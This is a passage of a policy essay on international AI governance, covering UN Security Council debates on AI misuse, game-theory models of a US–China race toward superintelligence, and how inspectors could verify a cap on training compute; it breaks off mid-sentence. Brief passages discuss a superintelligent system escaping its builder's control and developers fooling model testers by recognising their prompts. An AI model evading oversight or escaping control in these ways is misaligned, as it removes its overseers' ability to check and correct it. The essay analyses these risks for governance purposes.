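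The objection also comes from outside China. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that open-source tools help spread capability and control instead of concentrating them in a few companies or countries. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he called the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the asymmetry between attackers and defenders, the biggest risk. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it was also the victim of July's break-in.

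Chan's essay does not discuss open weights, a serious gap because a group denied help by every commercial service could download an open model instead. Qi's partial answer is to target clearly defined high-risk uses and avoid broad limits on the spread of AI. For example, a developer might leave the most hazardous material out of a model's training data, so that users can extract less dangerous knowledge from it, and test the model for dangerous biological help before publishing it. This would burden Chinese developers little as long as few models failed the test. As open models improve, more will probably fail, and the conflict between preventing misuse and releasing models openly will grow.

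### Hackers whom states employ or shelter

A misuse rule that used Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor might not cover a hacker who secretly works for a ministry, since the hacker may be acting under the state's lawful authority, but it would cover a criminal whom the police merely leave alone. A government accused of harbouring hackers would therefore have to either admit to directing them and take responsibility for the attack, or deny it and come under a duty to prosecute them.

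In practice, a state can usually claim that it did not know about an attack. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains that investigators may trace an attack to a particular device without learning who ordered it. To hold a state responsible, the victim has to show that it controlled, funded or supported the attackers, or at least knew of and tolerated them.

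States have already agreed that they should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts of this kind. This norm, which the General Assembly endorsed, is close to what a misuse rule would require, but it is voluntary. Governments were still discussing how to implement such norms in July 2026, at the first substantive session of the UN's permanent forum on cyber security, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

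A binding version would benefit countries whose companies and hospitals suffer the most criminal attacks, but any government that gets intelligence, money or deniable force from hackers would lose something. Chan proposes sharing information and opening hotlines, while acknowledging that past US–China cooperation on cybercrime was limited. If the suspect works for the other government, a shared warning could reach the suspect and reveal how the company noticed the attack. The hotline is more promising, since even hostile governments have reason to avoid retaliating against the wrong country.

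### Who counts as a terrorist

UN members have been negotiating a comprehensive convention on terrorism for more than two decades and still disagree on how to define it. This disagreement already has consequences for AI. Xinhua's *China calls for effective governance of emerging technologies to fight terrorism* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese diplomat Sun Lei urged the Security Council to keep new technologies from the "three forces" of violent terrorism, ethnic separatism and religious extremism. Sun also pressed Syria to act against the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that is on the Council's terrorism list but that the United States removed from one of its own terrorist lists in 2020.

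A broad definition would help governments that want foreign assistance against separatists or critics. They could ask an AI company in another country to identify its customers, or ask another government to cut off a group's access. The separatists and critics would be worse off, as would countries that shelter exiles and companies that promise their users privacy.

The Council has found it difficult to agree even on general language. On 11 September 2026 it issued its first statement on terrorism in five years, after tense talks over naming groups and over references to new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that the Council expressed deep concern about terrorists' use of new technologies and stressed that states need to cooperate against it.

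Resolution 1540 offers a way around the problem. It mentions terrorist purposes, but its ban covers any private actor who seeks the weapons, whatever the motive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar approach to the Council in September: narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments can apply such a ban without agreeing on who is a terrorist. The approach fails for incitement and recruitment, which Sun also listed among the abuses of AI, because those offences depend on the cause being promoted.

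### Poorer countries and access to technology

Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center writes that developing countries repeatedly voiced a fear of being left behind at the Security Council debate on AI that South Korea convened in September 2025. A rule against misuse could put them further behind. A cloud company that must investigate every large customer may turn away a start-up in a small, poorly documented market because checking it takes too much effort, and an exporter may refuse a licence for the same reason. The rule would have little effect on established suppliers and their home customers.

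Poorer countries would also gain from an effective rule. Qi points out that many are highly exposed to cybercrime and have little capacity to enforce laws against it, so even a small group could cause disproportionate disruption. These countries have reason to support the rule's aim but oppose some of its methods. The Chinese government has its own reason to take up their complaint, since open Chinese models are an obvious alternative for countries that American suppliers neglect. Fu told the Council that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

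Qi replies that cooperation should build up countries' institutions and technical safeguards. Sun asked for technology transfer, training and shared information. The little-used matching system under Resolution 1540 gives some reason to doubt promises of help. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty went further and recognised its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Chan's measures include no comparable bargain, and without one, governments with no laboratories of their own would take on burdens mainly for the benefit of others.

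### Biological and cyber misuse

These conflicts are much milder for biological weapons than for hacking. More than 180 countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention and renounced such weapons, and an engineered disease could spread back to the country that released it. Still, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining, and O'Hanlon notes that a verification system for the convention has been hard to achieve. But even a government with a secret programme has its own scientists, so it gains nothing when a chatbot helps a terrorist.

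Governments themselves conduct hacking operations. Chinese state-sponsored operators used Claude in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Pytlak mentions that cyber operations reportedly played a supporting role in the US military operation in Venezuela in January 2026. An agency that breaks into foreign networks benefits when software flaws stay unrepaired, and it wants the same capable models that a misuse rule would keep from criminals. Defenders also want these models, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it. A rule could exempt governments and security companies, but hackers working covertly for a state could then take advantage of the exemption.

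Chan proposes common guidelines for cyber, chemical and biological outputs, while Qi's example of a first step mentions only chemical and biological ones. A rule limited to biological weapons looks much easier to agree on, but it would leave out cyber misuse, which already has documented cases.

### What the Security Council has done so far

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At the September 2025 debate, the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control of AI (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security on 31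 December 2025. Pytlak notes that the statement takes no direct position on AI governance, because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have a role in it.

The meeting France convened on 23 September 2026 was the Security Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for harm, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. Kratsios answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and, Xinhua reported, that rapid frontier progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at the national level.

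Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that AI's military capabilities were within reach of non-state armed groups as well as states. He called for common baselines for frontier AI and for credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An informal Council expert group on technology, peace and security had first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues. The group can inform Council members but cannot bind anyone, and by late November 2026 the Council had adopted no resolution requiring states to control AI.

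To impose a binding duty under Chapter VII, the Security Council would first need to find that AI misuse threatens international peace. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) says the Council's thinking on how AI bears on such findings is underdeveloped. It also says the permanent members lack the consensus to create a dedicated body, and recommends adapting the Council's existing tools instead.

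The American and Russian objections would rule out international inspectors or a cap on training. They do not clearly rule out a narrow duty on biological misuse that each state would carry out through its own laws, and China's call for action against terrorist and criminal abuse suggests it might support one. However, the United States, which was the main promoter of Resolution 1540, has so far put most of its effort on AI in the Council into resisting global governance.

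## Relative gains and sovereignty costs as obstacles to limits on frontier development

A government may refuse a cap on frontier training because it fears that a rival would gain an advantage, or because it does not want outsiders deciding what its laboratories may build. International relations scholars call the first a concern about *relative gains* and the second a concern about *sovereignty costs*. Debates about AI treaties often merge the two, but they call for different remedies, and some remedies for one make the other worse.

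### Fear of a rival's advantage

A state's relative gains from an agreement are its gains compared with its rival's. The idea became prominent in a 1980s debate about how far states can cooperate when there is no authority above them. Liberal institutionalists argued that international institutions help states cooperate, partly by making cheating harder. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that a state may refuse even an agreement that nobody would break. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco describes a state's fundamental goal as "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". A state will therefore decline or leave an agreement that brings it large benefits if it expects its partner to benefit more.

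Concern about relative gains could cause a training cap to fail. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models run about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a treaty stopped both countries at the same amount of training compute, Chinese developers could reach that limit and catch up. Even if the treaty might make both countries safer, the United States could reject it because it would be giving up an existing lead, while China would give up only the chance of gaining one.

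Two articles from 1991 limit how widely Grieco's argument applies. Robert Powell argued that states care about relative gains only when a rival could turn its gain into a successful attack, which depends on how destructive war would be. If war would ruin both sides, a state can safely let its rival gain more. Duncan Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but found that the effect weakens as more states take part. He also found that relative gains matter much less unless the states already face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated.

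Powell's point suggests that relative gains should matter less between the United States and China because both have nuclear weapons, unless AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Snidal's point suggests that relative gains should matter more, because frontier AI development is close to a contest between two states.

The history of arms control mostly supports Grieco. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre observe that most of the world has renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. They explain the difference by military value, since states most often agree to control weapons that are not especially useful to them. They also find that agreements are easier when fewer countries have to join. The small number of leaders in AI should therefore make a cap easier to negotiate, though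 it also makes each leader more sensitive to what the others gain.

### Loss of authority

Kenneth Abbott and Snidal developed the idea of sovereignty costs in a 2000 article on why states choose binding or non-binding agreements. They described a legal arrangement by how strongly it obliges states, how precisely it defines their duties, and how much power it delegates to a body such as a court or an inspectorate. The cost can be as small as having to act differently on one issue. It grows when a state gives up authority over a whole area of policy, and it is greatest when outsiders interfere in the relationship between a government and its citizens or territory. States can reduce the cost by keeping their duties vague or non-binding, delegating little, or adding escape clauses.

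Resolution 1540 imposes strong obligations on states, but it is imprecise and delegates almost no authority. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would be binding, would set its limit in FLOP, and would give inspectors continuing access to chips. By Abbott and Snidal's measures, its sovereignty costs would be about as high as a treaty's can be.

A state can face a sovereignty cost without having a rival. In 2004, India objected that the Security Council was making law for national parliaments, not that another country would gain more from the resolution. Conversely, a government might refuse a voluntary pause in training, with no legal duty and no inspectors, because it expected its rival to carry on, even though the pause would take away none of its authority.

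### A race between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to race for more capable AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If one races alone and keeps control of its AI, it gets 10 and the other gets −5. If both race and neither loses control, they end up level and each gets 0. A catastrophic loss of control by either state gives both −50. The numbers are arbitrary, but their order is plausible. The payoffs for leading and trailing include the value of relative position.

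If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 10 − 60*p*. This exceeds the payoff of 4 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 0.10. Below that level, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as a second racer adds little to the danger, so the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the chance is 0.12 if one state races and 0.15 if both do, because competition leaves less time for safety work. The expected payoffs to one state are:

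| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | −10.4 |
| **State races** | 2.8 | −7.5 |

The −10.4 combines an 88% chance of falling behind with a 12% chance of a catastrophe that the state did nothing to cause. The state does better by holding back if its rival holds back (4 against 2.8), and by racing if its rival races (−7.5 against −10.4). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, though a race is much worse for both states.

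A mistake can push two states from restraint into a race. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of Germany and Britain, which at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by accident, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

With the payoffs in the table, a state in a trust dilemma should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 71% likely to do the same. If the danger of catastrophe rises to 0.20 with one racer and 0.25 with two, this threshold falls to 20%. At 0.30 and 0.38, the state should hold back even if its rival races. Fear of catastrophe can therefore reduce or replace the need for trust, so an agreement between governments that share this fear needs less compliance checking.

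A sovereignty cost affects the calculation differently, because it lowers the value of mutual restraint whatever the rival does. At the 12% risk, mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state and racing alone is worth 2.8, so the state gains nothing by leaving the agreement as long as inspections and lost freedom of decision reduce its payoff by less than 1.2. A larger reduction would tempt it to leave, even though the agreement might still be far better for it than an even race.

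A misuse rule has a simpler structure. Suppose a state loses 1 by making its developers block help with pathogens but avoids harm worth 3, and the same rule in the rival country spares it a further 2. If the rival adopts the rule, the state gets 4 by adopting it and 2 by declining. If the rival declines, the state gets 2 by adopting and 0 by declining. Adopting is better either way, so neither state has to trust or inspect the other.

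That result depends on the rule working even when only one country adopts it. If a terrorist refused by American models can switch to a Chinese model with weaker safeguards, as Chan fears, an American rule alone might prevent harm worth only 0.5, which is less than the rule costs. Each government would then need some assurance that the other would comply, as with a cap. But cheating would not give either a military lead, so the temptation would be much weaker.

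### Whether fear of losing control unites the racers

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the leading states are in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The paper responds to Americans who want a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) before China does. ASI would far exceed human performance at almost all cognitive tasks. The case for racing assumes that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and tries to show that they make racing self-defeating.

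Their reasoning follows a race through three stages:

1. **Before ASI exists**, a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the data centres or chip factories involved. It might steal the technology instead, but then the racing state would not gain much of a lead.
2. **Once ASI exists**, a system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require a very sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
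3. **If the state keeps control**, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer not to build ASI if the other did not build it either. In their illustration, a state gets 10 from mutual cooperation, 2 from defecting against a cooperator, 1 from mutual defection, and 0 from cooperating against a defector. (Their printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With those payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will cooperate in order to cooperate itself, compared with 71% in the example above. They therefore argue that verification could be "far from perfect", but this follows from their assumption that mutual cooperation is worth far more than any other outcome.

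Another of their examples shows how a state could fear losing control of ASI and still race to build it. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20% chance that, if it held back, China would build ASI and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that cares only about national survival would build ASI. By the same arithmetic, an agreement would have to reduce the second risk to below 10% before restraint became the safer choice.

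#### The value of winning

A decisive advantage would make winning more attractive as well as making loss of control more dangerous. If a sole lead is worth *L* and the other payoffs stay the same, racing alone beats mutual restraint whenever the chance of catastrophe is below (*L* − 4)/(*L* + 50). That threshold is 10% for a lead worth 10 and 32.5% for a lead worth 30. Katzke and Futerman avoid this difficulty by assuming that states seek security rather than dominance, so a lead is worth little beyond the protection it provides. A government that wants dominance, or thinks its rival does, would calculate differently.

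The political scientist James Fearon questions the military premise in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even AI as capable as people across most tasks would not let one nuclear power safely disarm another. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons or keep them off networks, and the attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a lead is worth less. If its value is 6, the threshold falls to under 4%, and on Powell's reasoning both sides could worry less about relative gains. In the same volume, however, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage would have the same reason to race or to attack.

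#### The need for shared beliefs

Mutual restraint also requires both governments to think the danger is serious. Suppose one accepts the 12% and 15% risks above, while the other puts them at 5% and 6%. If its rival holds back, the optimistic government expects 7 from racing and 4 from holding back. If its rival races, it expects −3 from racing and about −7 from holding back. It will therefore race in either case, and once the worried government realises this, its best reply is to race as well.

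Even two worried governments could race if each doubted that the other was worried. Katzke and Futerman write that rational states which recognised each other as rational would need little verification. This is true if they also agree about the risk, but two rational governments can draw different conclusions from the same uncertain evidence.

Specialists agree to some extent. Finke notes that leading AI figures from both the United States and China signed a 2023 statement comparing the danger from AI with that of nuclear war. In early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would favour slower development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. But none of these people decides national policy, and the American delegate spoke against a pause at the Security Council. Finke also expects that American and Chinese experts surveyed about the risks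 now would give many contradictory answers. The Manhattan Trap argues well that informed governments should want an agreement, but it gives weaker grounds for predicting that they will seek one.

### When proof of compliance exposes the state

Two governments that both preferred restraint would still need some way to confirm each other's restraint. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limits, even to avoid an arms race, because inspectors would learn too much. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could always prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors.

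In their model, one state may arm secretly while another monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay.
- **Security:** monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, using what it has learned.

The transparency requirement sets a minimum for the probability of detecting a violation, and the security requirement sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. The minimum rises when a state could arm quickly, when doing so would greatly shift the balance of power, or when the weapon resembles civilian technology. The maximum falls when the inspected sites contain other secrets.

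They find, surprisingly, that the two sides could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more than it would have without a deal, because its rival would notice at once and respond as if there had been no deal. By complying, both states would save the cost of the arms race.

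Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms rivalries that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the American government, which invaded in 2003.
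- **The years between the world wars.** France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed militarily weaker. Britain resisted them because they might reveal its own weaknesses. The powers did manage to limit large warships, which each could count through ordinary espionage.
- **The Cold War.** Most American–Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. A deal with inspections, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, became possible once both governments judged that inspections would expose little else.

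These cases suggest that governments often refuse inspectors because they worry about relative gains, even when they talk about sovereignty. The harm comes from what a rival could do with leaked information, so an inspectorate that leaked nothing would prevent that harm. A government that objected to outside authority itself would still refuse such an inspectorate.

In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the theory to AI, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look nearly identical, and both are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for use, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe contrast this with inspections of nuclear power plants, which reveal little about a country's conventional forces.

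Katzke and Futerman agree that this rules out arms control for AI in general, but they think ASI is an exception. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and no economy yet depends on ASI. A state could also keep its big training clusters away from the computers that run its military AI, so that inspectors at one would learn little about the other. They acknowledge this would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

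Their exception suits a high cap better than a low one. Scher and colleagues propose a cap so low that inspectors would have to watch ordinary commercial training runs. A cap well above current commercial practice would affect fewer sites and trade secrets, but it would allow more dangerous models.

Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Katzke and Futerman more deeply about decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman think an overwhelming advantage makes an agreement worth having. Vaynman and Volpe write that cooperation is possible only if a secret lead would be short-lived and limited in value, because otherwise no state would risk being cheated. The model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* helps reconcile these views. A larger advantage makes both states more eager for a deal, but it also raises the minimum monitoring they require. Whether an agreement is possible then depends on how much inspectors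 can see without learning other secrets.

### Rivals who collude against third parties

In 2015, Coe and Vaynman published a theory of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that explains why rivals cooperate quite readily to keep weapons from others (discussed in Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). Most states complied voluntarily because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. A few still wanted the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop them. This way they shared the burden of enforcement, and neither could exploit the other's efforts. On this account, they did so because of their experience with newly nuclear allies. France had become difficult within NATO, and China had fallen out with Moscow.

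The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the motive. He argues that the superpowers cooperated because the Soviet Union had become able to devastate the United States, which made both want to stabilise Europe, and because Moscow feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. Nuti adds that wider strategy took priority when it conflicted with non-proliferation. Hal Brands, another reviewer, gives the example of Pakistan. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said at the time that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

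Whichever motive mattered more, two bitter rivals cooperated against third parties while continuing their own arms race. Denying the bomb to others did not require either superpower to give up its own weapons. This supports proposition 1, since a rule against terrorists with pathogens has the same structure. The match is imperfect because the third parties in the nuclear case were states, which could bargain and respond to threats. Terrorist groups are harder to bargain with, but they have no claim to equal treatment, and few governments would openly defend them.

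The same theory is less encouraging about a cap that binds everyone, because the leaders might instead agree to keep other countries from building frontier AI while continuing to build it themselves. Vaynman and Volpe propose a related arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set stricter rules for outsiders. The cartel would aim to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, and its members could go on developing stronger models. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States and China could run it alone, because several other countries and many companies also matter.

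Such collusion may be harder now than in the 1960s. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a brief on American, Chinese and Russian nuclear policy, warns that great-power competition is eroding the cooperation that supported non-proliferation. If rivalry can weaken an arrangement that has lasted for decades, a new AI arrangement would be at least as vulnerable.

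### Exit rights and other remedies

Finke treats sovereignty as something treaty designers can protect, mainly by letting states withdraw. A government's view of AI may change quickly, so it will be reluctant to join an agreement it cannot leave. Finke reviews earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none specifies conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most instead address states that want to leave early.

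The agreement that Finke recommends would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The organisation could not impose those conditions without the parties' consent. If the parties failed to agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

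Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on the time it takes to build a data centre. The scenario is a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts building. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have just enough warning to withdraw and stay ahead. A four-month notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

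This clause would reassure a government worried about its freedom of action but could alarm one worried about its rival. A state could buy chips and prepare sites while still a member, give notice, and start a large training run four months later, before its rival was ready. In a trust dilemma, that possibility lowers each side's confidence and makes a race more likely. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but many states still do not accept North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke would leave the clause out if no country outside the agreement could realistically catch up.

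Other remedies involve similar trade-offs:

| Remedy | Effect on fear of a rival's advantage | Effect on sovereignty cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal at short notice | Increases it, because a rival can prepare and then leave | Reduces it |
| Fixed term, renewed by agreement | Increases it as the end approaches and developers prepare to resume | Reduces it |
| International inspectors | Reduces it, if they do not leak secrets | Increases it |
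| Each government checks itself | Increases it | Reduces it |
| Compensation for the state that gives up more | Reduces it | Leaves it mostly unchanged |
| Joint research on the risks | Reduces it, if the two sides' beliefs converge | Leaves it mostly unchanged |

Compensation and joint research are attractive because they address relative gains without increasing sovereignty costs. But compensation would be hard to set because nobody knows what a lead in AI is worth. Joint research might show that the danger is smaller than feared, which would weaken the case for a cap.

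Finke expects governments to care less about sovereignty as they become more afraid, and cites as precedent the nuclear inspections that states accepted in the 1960s. That precedent is weaker than it looks because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to open their own arsenals. The two countries later accepted inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which is better evidence that leading powers will tolerate foreign inspectors on their territory when the inspections are mutual and reveal little beyond what they are meant to check.

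### Which obstacle binds which states

For the United States and China, relative gains are probably a greater obstacle to a cap than sovereignty costs. They are the only two countries with a realistic chance of a sole lead, so each has the most to lose if the other cheats. Much of their resistance to inspectors would also come from concern about what a rival might learn. An arrangement that let each government confirm that the other had stopped, without revealing much more, might do a lot to address their main concern, while a withdrawal clause or vaguer wording would do little.

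Sovereignty costs still matter to the United States. Its delegates have rejected international AI governance in general, not only where China would benefit. But they object mostly to UN bodies and centralised control. That objection would not necessarily prevent a direct agreement with China in which each government enforced the limit at home.

Most other countries are unlikely to win the race, so they would lose little from a cap. It might even help them, because they could catch up while the leaders stopped. Relative gains should also concern them less, since Snidal argues that such gains matter less among many states than between two. Exceptions are likely where neighbours are rivals. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes nuclear proliferation as a large number of prisoner's dilemmas between local enemies.

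These countries would lose authority under a cap. Two larger powers would probably write the rules, and inspectors might enter data centres in countries that had no say in the rules. The loss would be small for a country with no large data centres and no plans for them. It would be much greater for a country such as France or India, which wants its own AI industry and would have to accept a limit on it before it had reached the frontier. Verdier argues that the superpowers brought other states into the nuclear regime with a mixture of threats and bribes. Finke likewise expects the members of an AI agreement to press others to join. Exit rights, a fixed term and a real vote on when to raise the cap would help these countries more than Washington or Beijing.

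## What inspectors would need to see under each kind of rule

Inspectors checking a misuse rule mainly need to see whether a government controls private actors on its territory, while those checking a cap on training need to see whether the government itself, or a laboratory it protects, is secretly building a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars deceiving inspectors, and aims for checks strong enough to make a forbidden training run take at least a hundred times longer. A terrorist group has no such budget, and the government of the country where it operates usually wants to catch it. Checks on a misuse rule can therefore be much weaker and still be useful, except where a government employs or shelters hackers.

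### Laws, model tests and security audits

The lightest check on a misuse rule is to read what governments report about their own laws, as the 1540 Committee does. Such reports would show whether companies must have safeguards, but not whether the safeguards work.

Testing the models gives a more direct answer. If a model is on public sale, a tester can open an account, make hazardous requests and count the refusals, without entering a building or asking a government's permission. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out several weaknesses of relying on public products. Tests of these products don't cover models that a developer uses only in private. A dishonest developer may also recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses and try to fool them. And if a model gives dangerous help, the test doesn't show whether someone trained its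 safeguards away or they never worked.

Private models matter less for a misuse rule, because terrorists can't use them either unless they steal them. Special treatment of testers is a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. It would compute a digital fingerprint of the model, which inspectors could compare with that of the model customers use. They rated its feasibility as medium and expected it to take one to four years. At the time, NVIDIA's version worked on only one chip at a time, and NVIDIA had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has since used this kind of technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a developer of privacy software.

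Auditors of weight security check whether a thief could copy the model. They would need to know who can access the files, how the company monitors those employees, and what can leave the data centre's network. This is the most intrusive of the ordinary misuse checks, because a list of a company's weak points is what a foreign intelligence service would most like to have. A government could do the audit itself and send other countries only the result. That would protect the company's secrets, but the other countries would have to trust the government's report.

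### The thresholds in the draft treaty

Inspectors would need to see far more to enforce a cap on training, as the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 shows. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for those above 10^22 FLOP, and limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving those published models.

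Every cluster above the draft's 16-chip threshold (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The threshold reflects how long a cluster would need to break the cap. If each chip sustains about 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them need 10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) seconds, or roughly two years. Larger clusters are much faster, but they are also easier to find:

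| Cluster size (H100 chips or equivalent) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

A cluster of about 1,000 chips could exceed the cap in less than two weeks, yet it is only a tenth of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. This is the main reason a cap this low needs on-site inspectors.

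The hardware threshold would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. Unless that progress stopped, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to concern them.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

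Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would register its covered clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified that they were destroyed.

Inspectors would then compare the register with the chips in the racks. Scher and Thiergart rate such counts as highly feasible within a year. They advise tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. New advanced chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 plants make them.

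Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If 1% of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, stayed off the register, they could form a cluster able to break the cap in 12 days. To find such chips, governments would search sales records, interview technicians, protect whistleblowers and look for unusual electricity use. The search could also reach industries unrelated to AI. The draft's appendix raises the possibility of inspecting every aluminium smelter, because smelters use about as much power as a large data centre and could conceal one.

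Remote checks might replace some of these visits. A chip could answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart expected this to take two to four years, mainly because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers the same technique for enforcing export controls. It rates the technique "not invasive" and classes it as novel, meaning that export authorities were not yet using it.

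### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors would need to know whether chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, which a count of chips does not show. With continuous access to the covered clusters, they could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and ask operators to declare each job. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine.

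Before each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would also have to open all its training code and data to review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, though they could not take any data away. A company like OpenAI or DeepSeek would therefore have to show its methods to officials from its main rival's country. The draft's commentary, however, says that such runs need only be reported, so the intention is not quite clear.

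Scher and Thiergart describe several methods that would reveal less:

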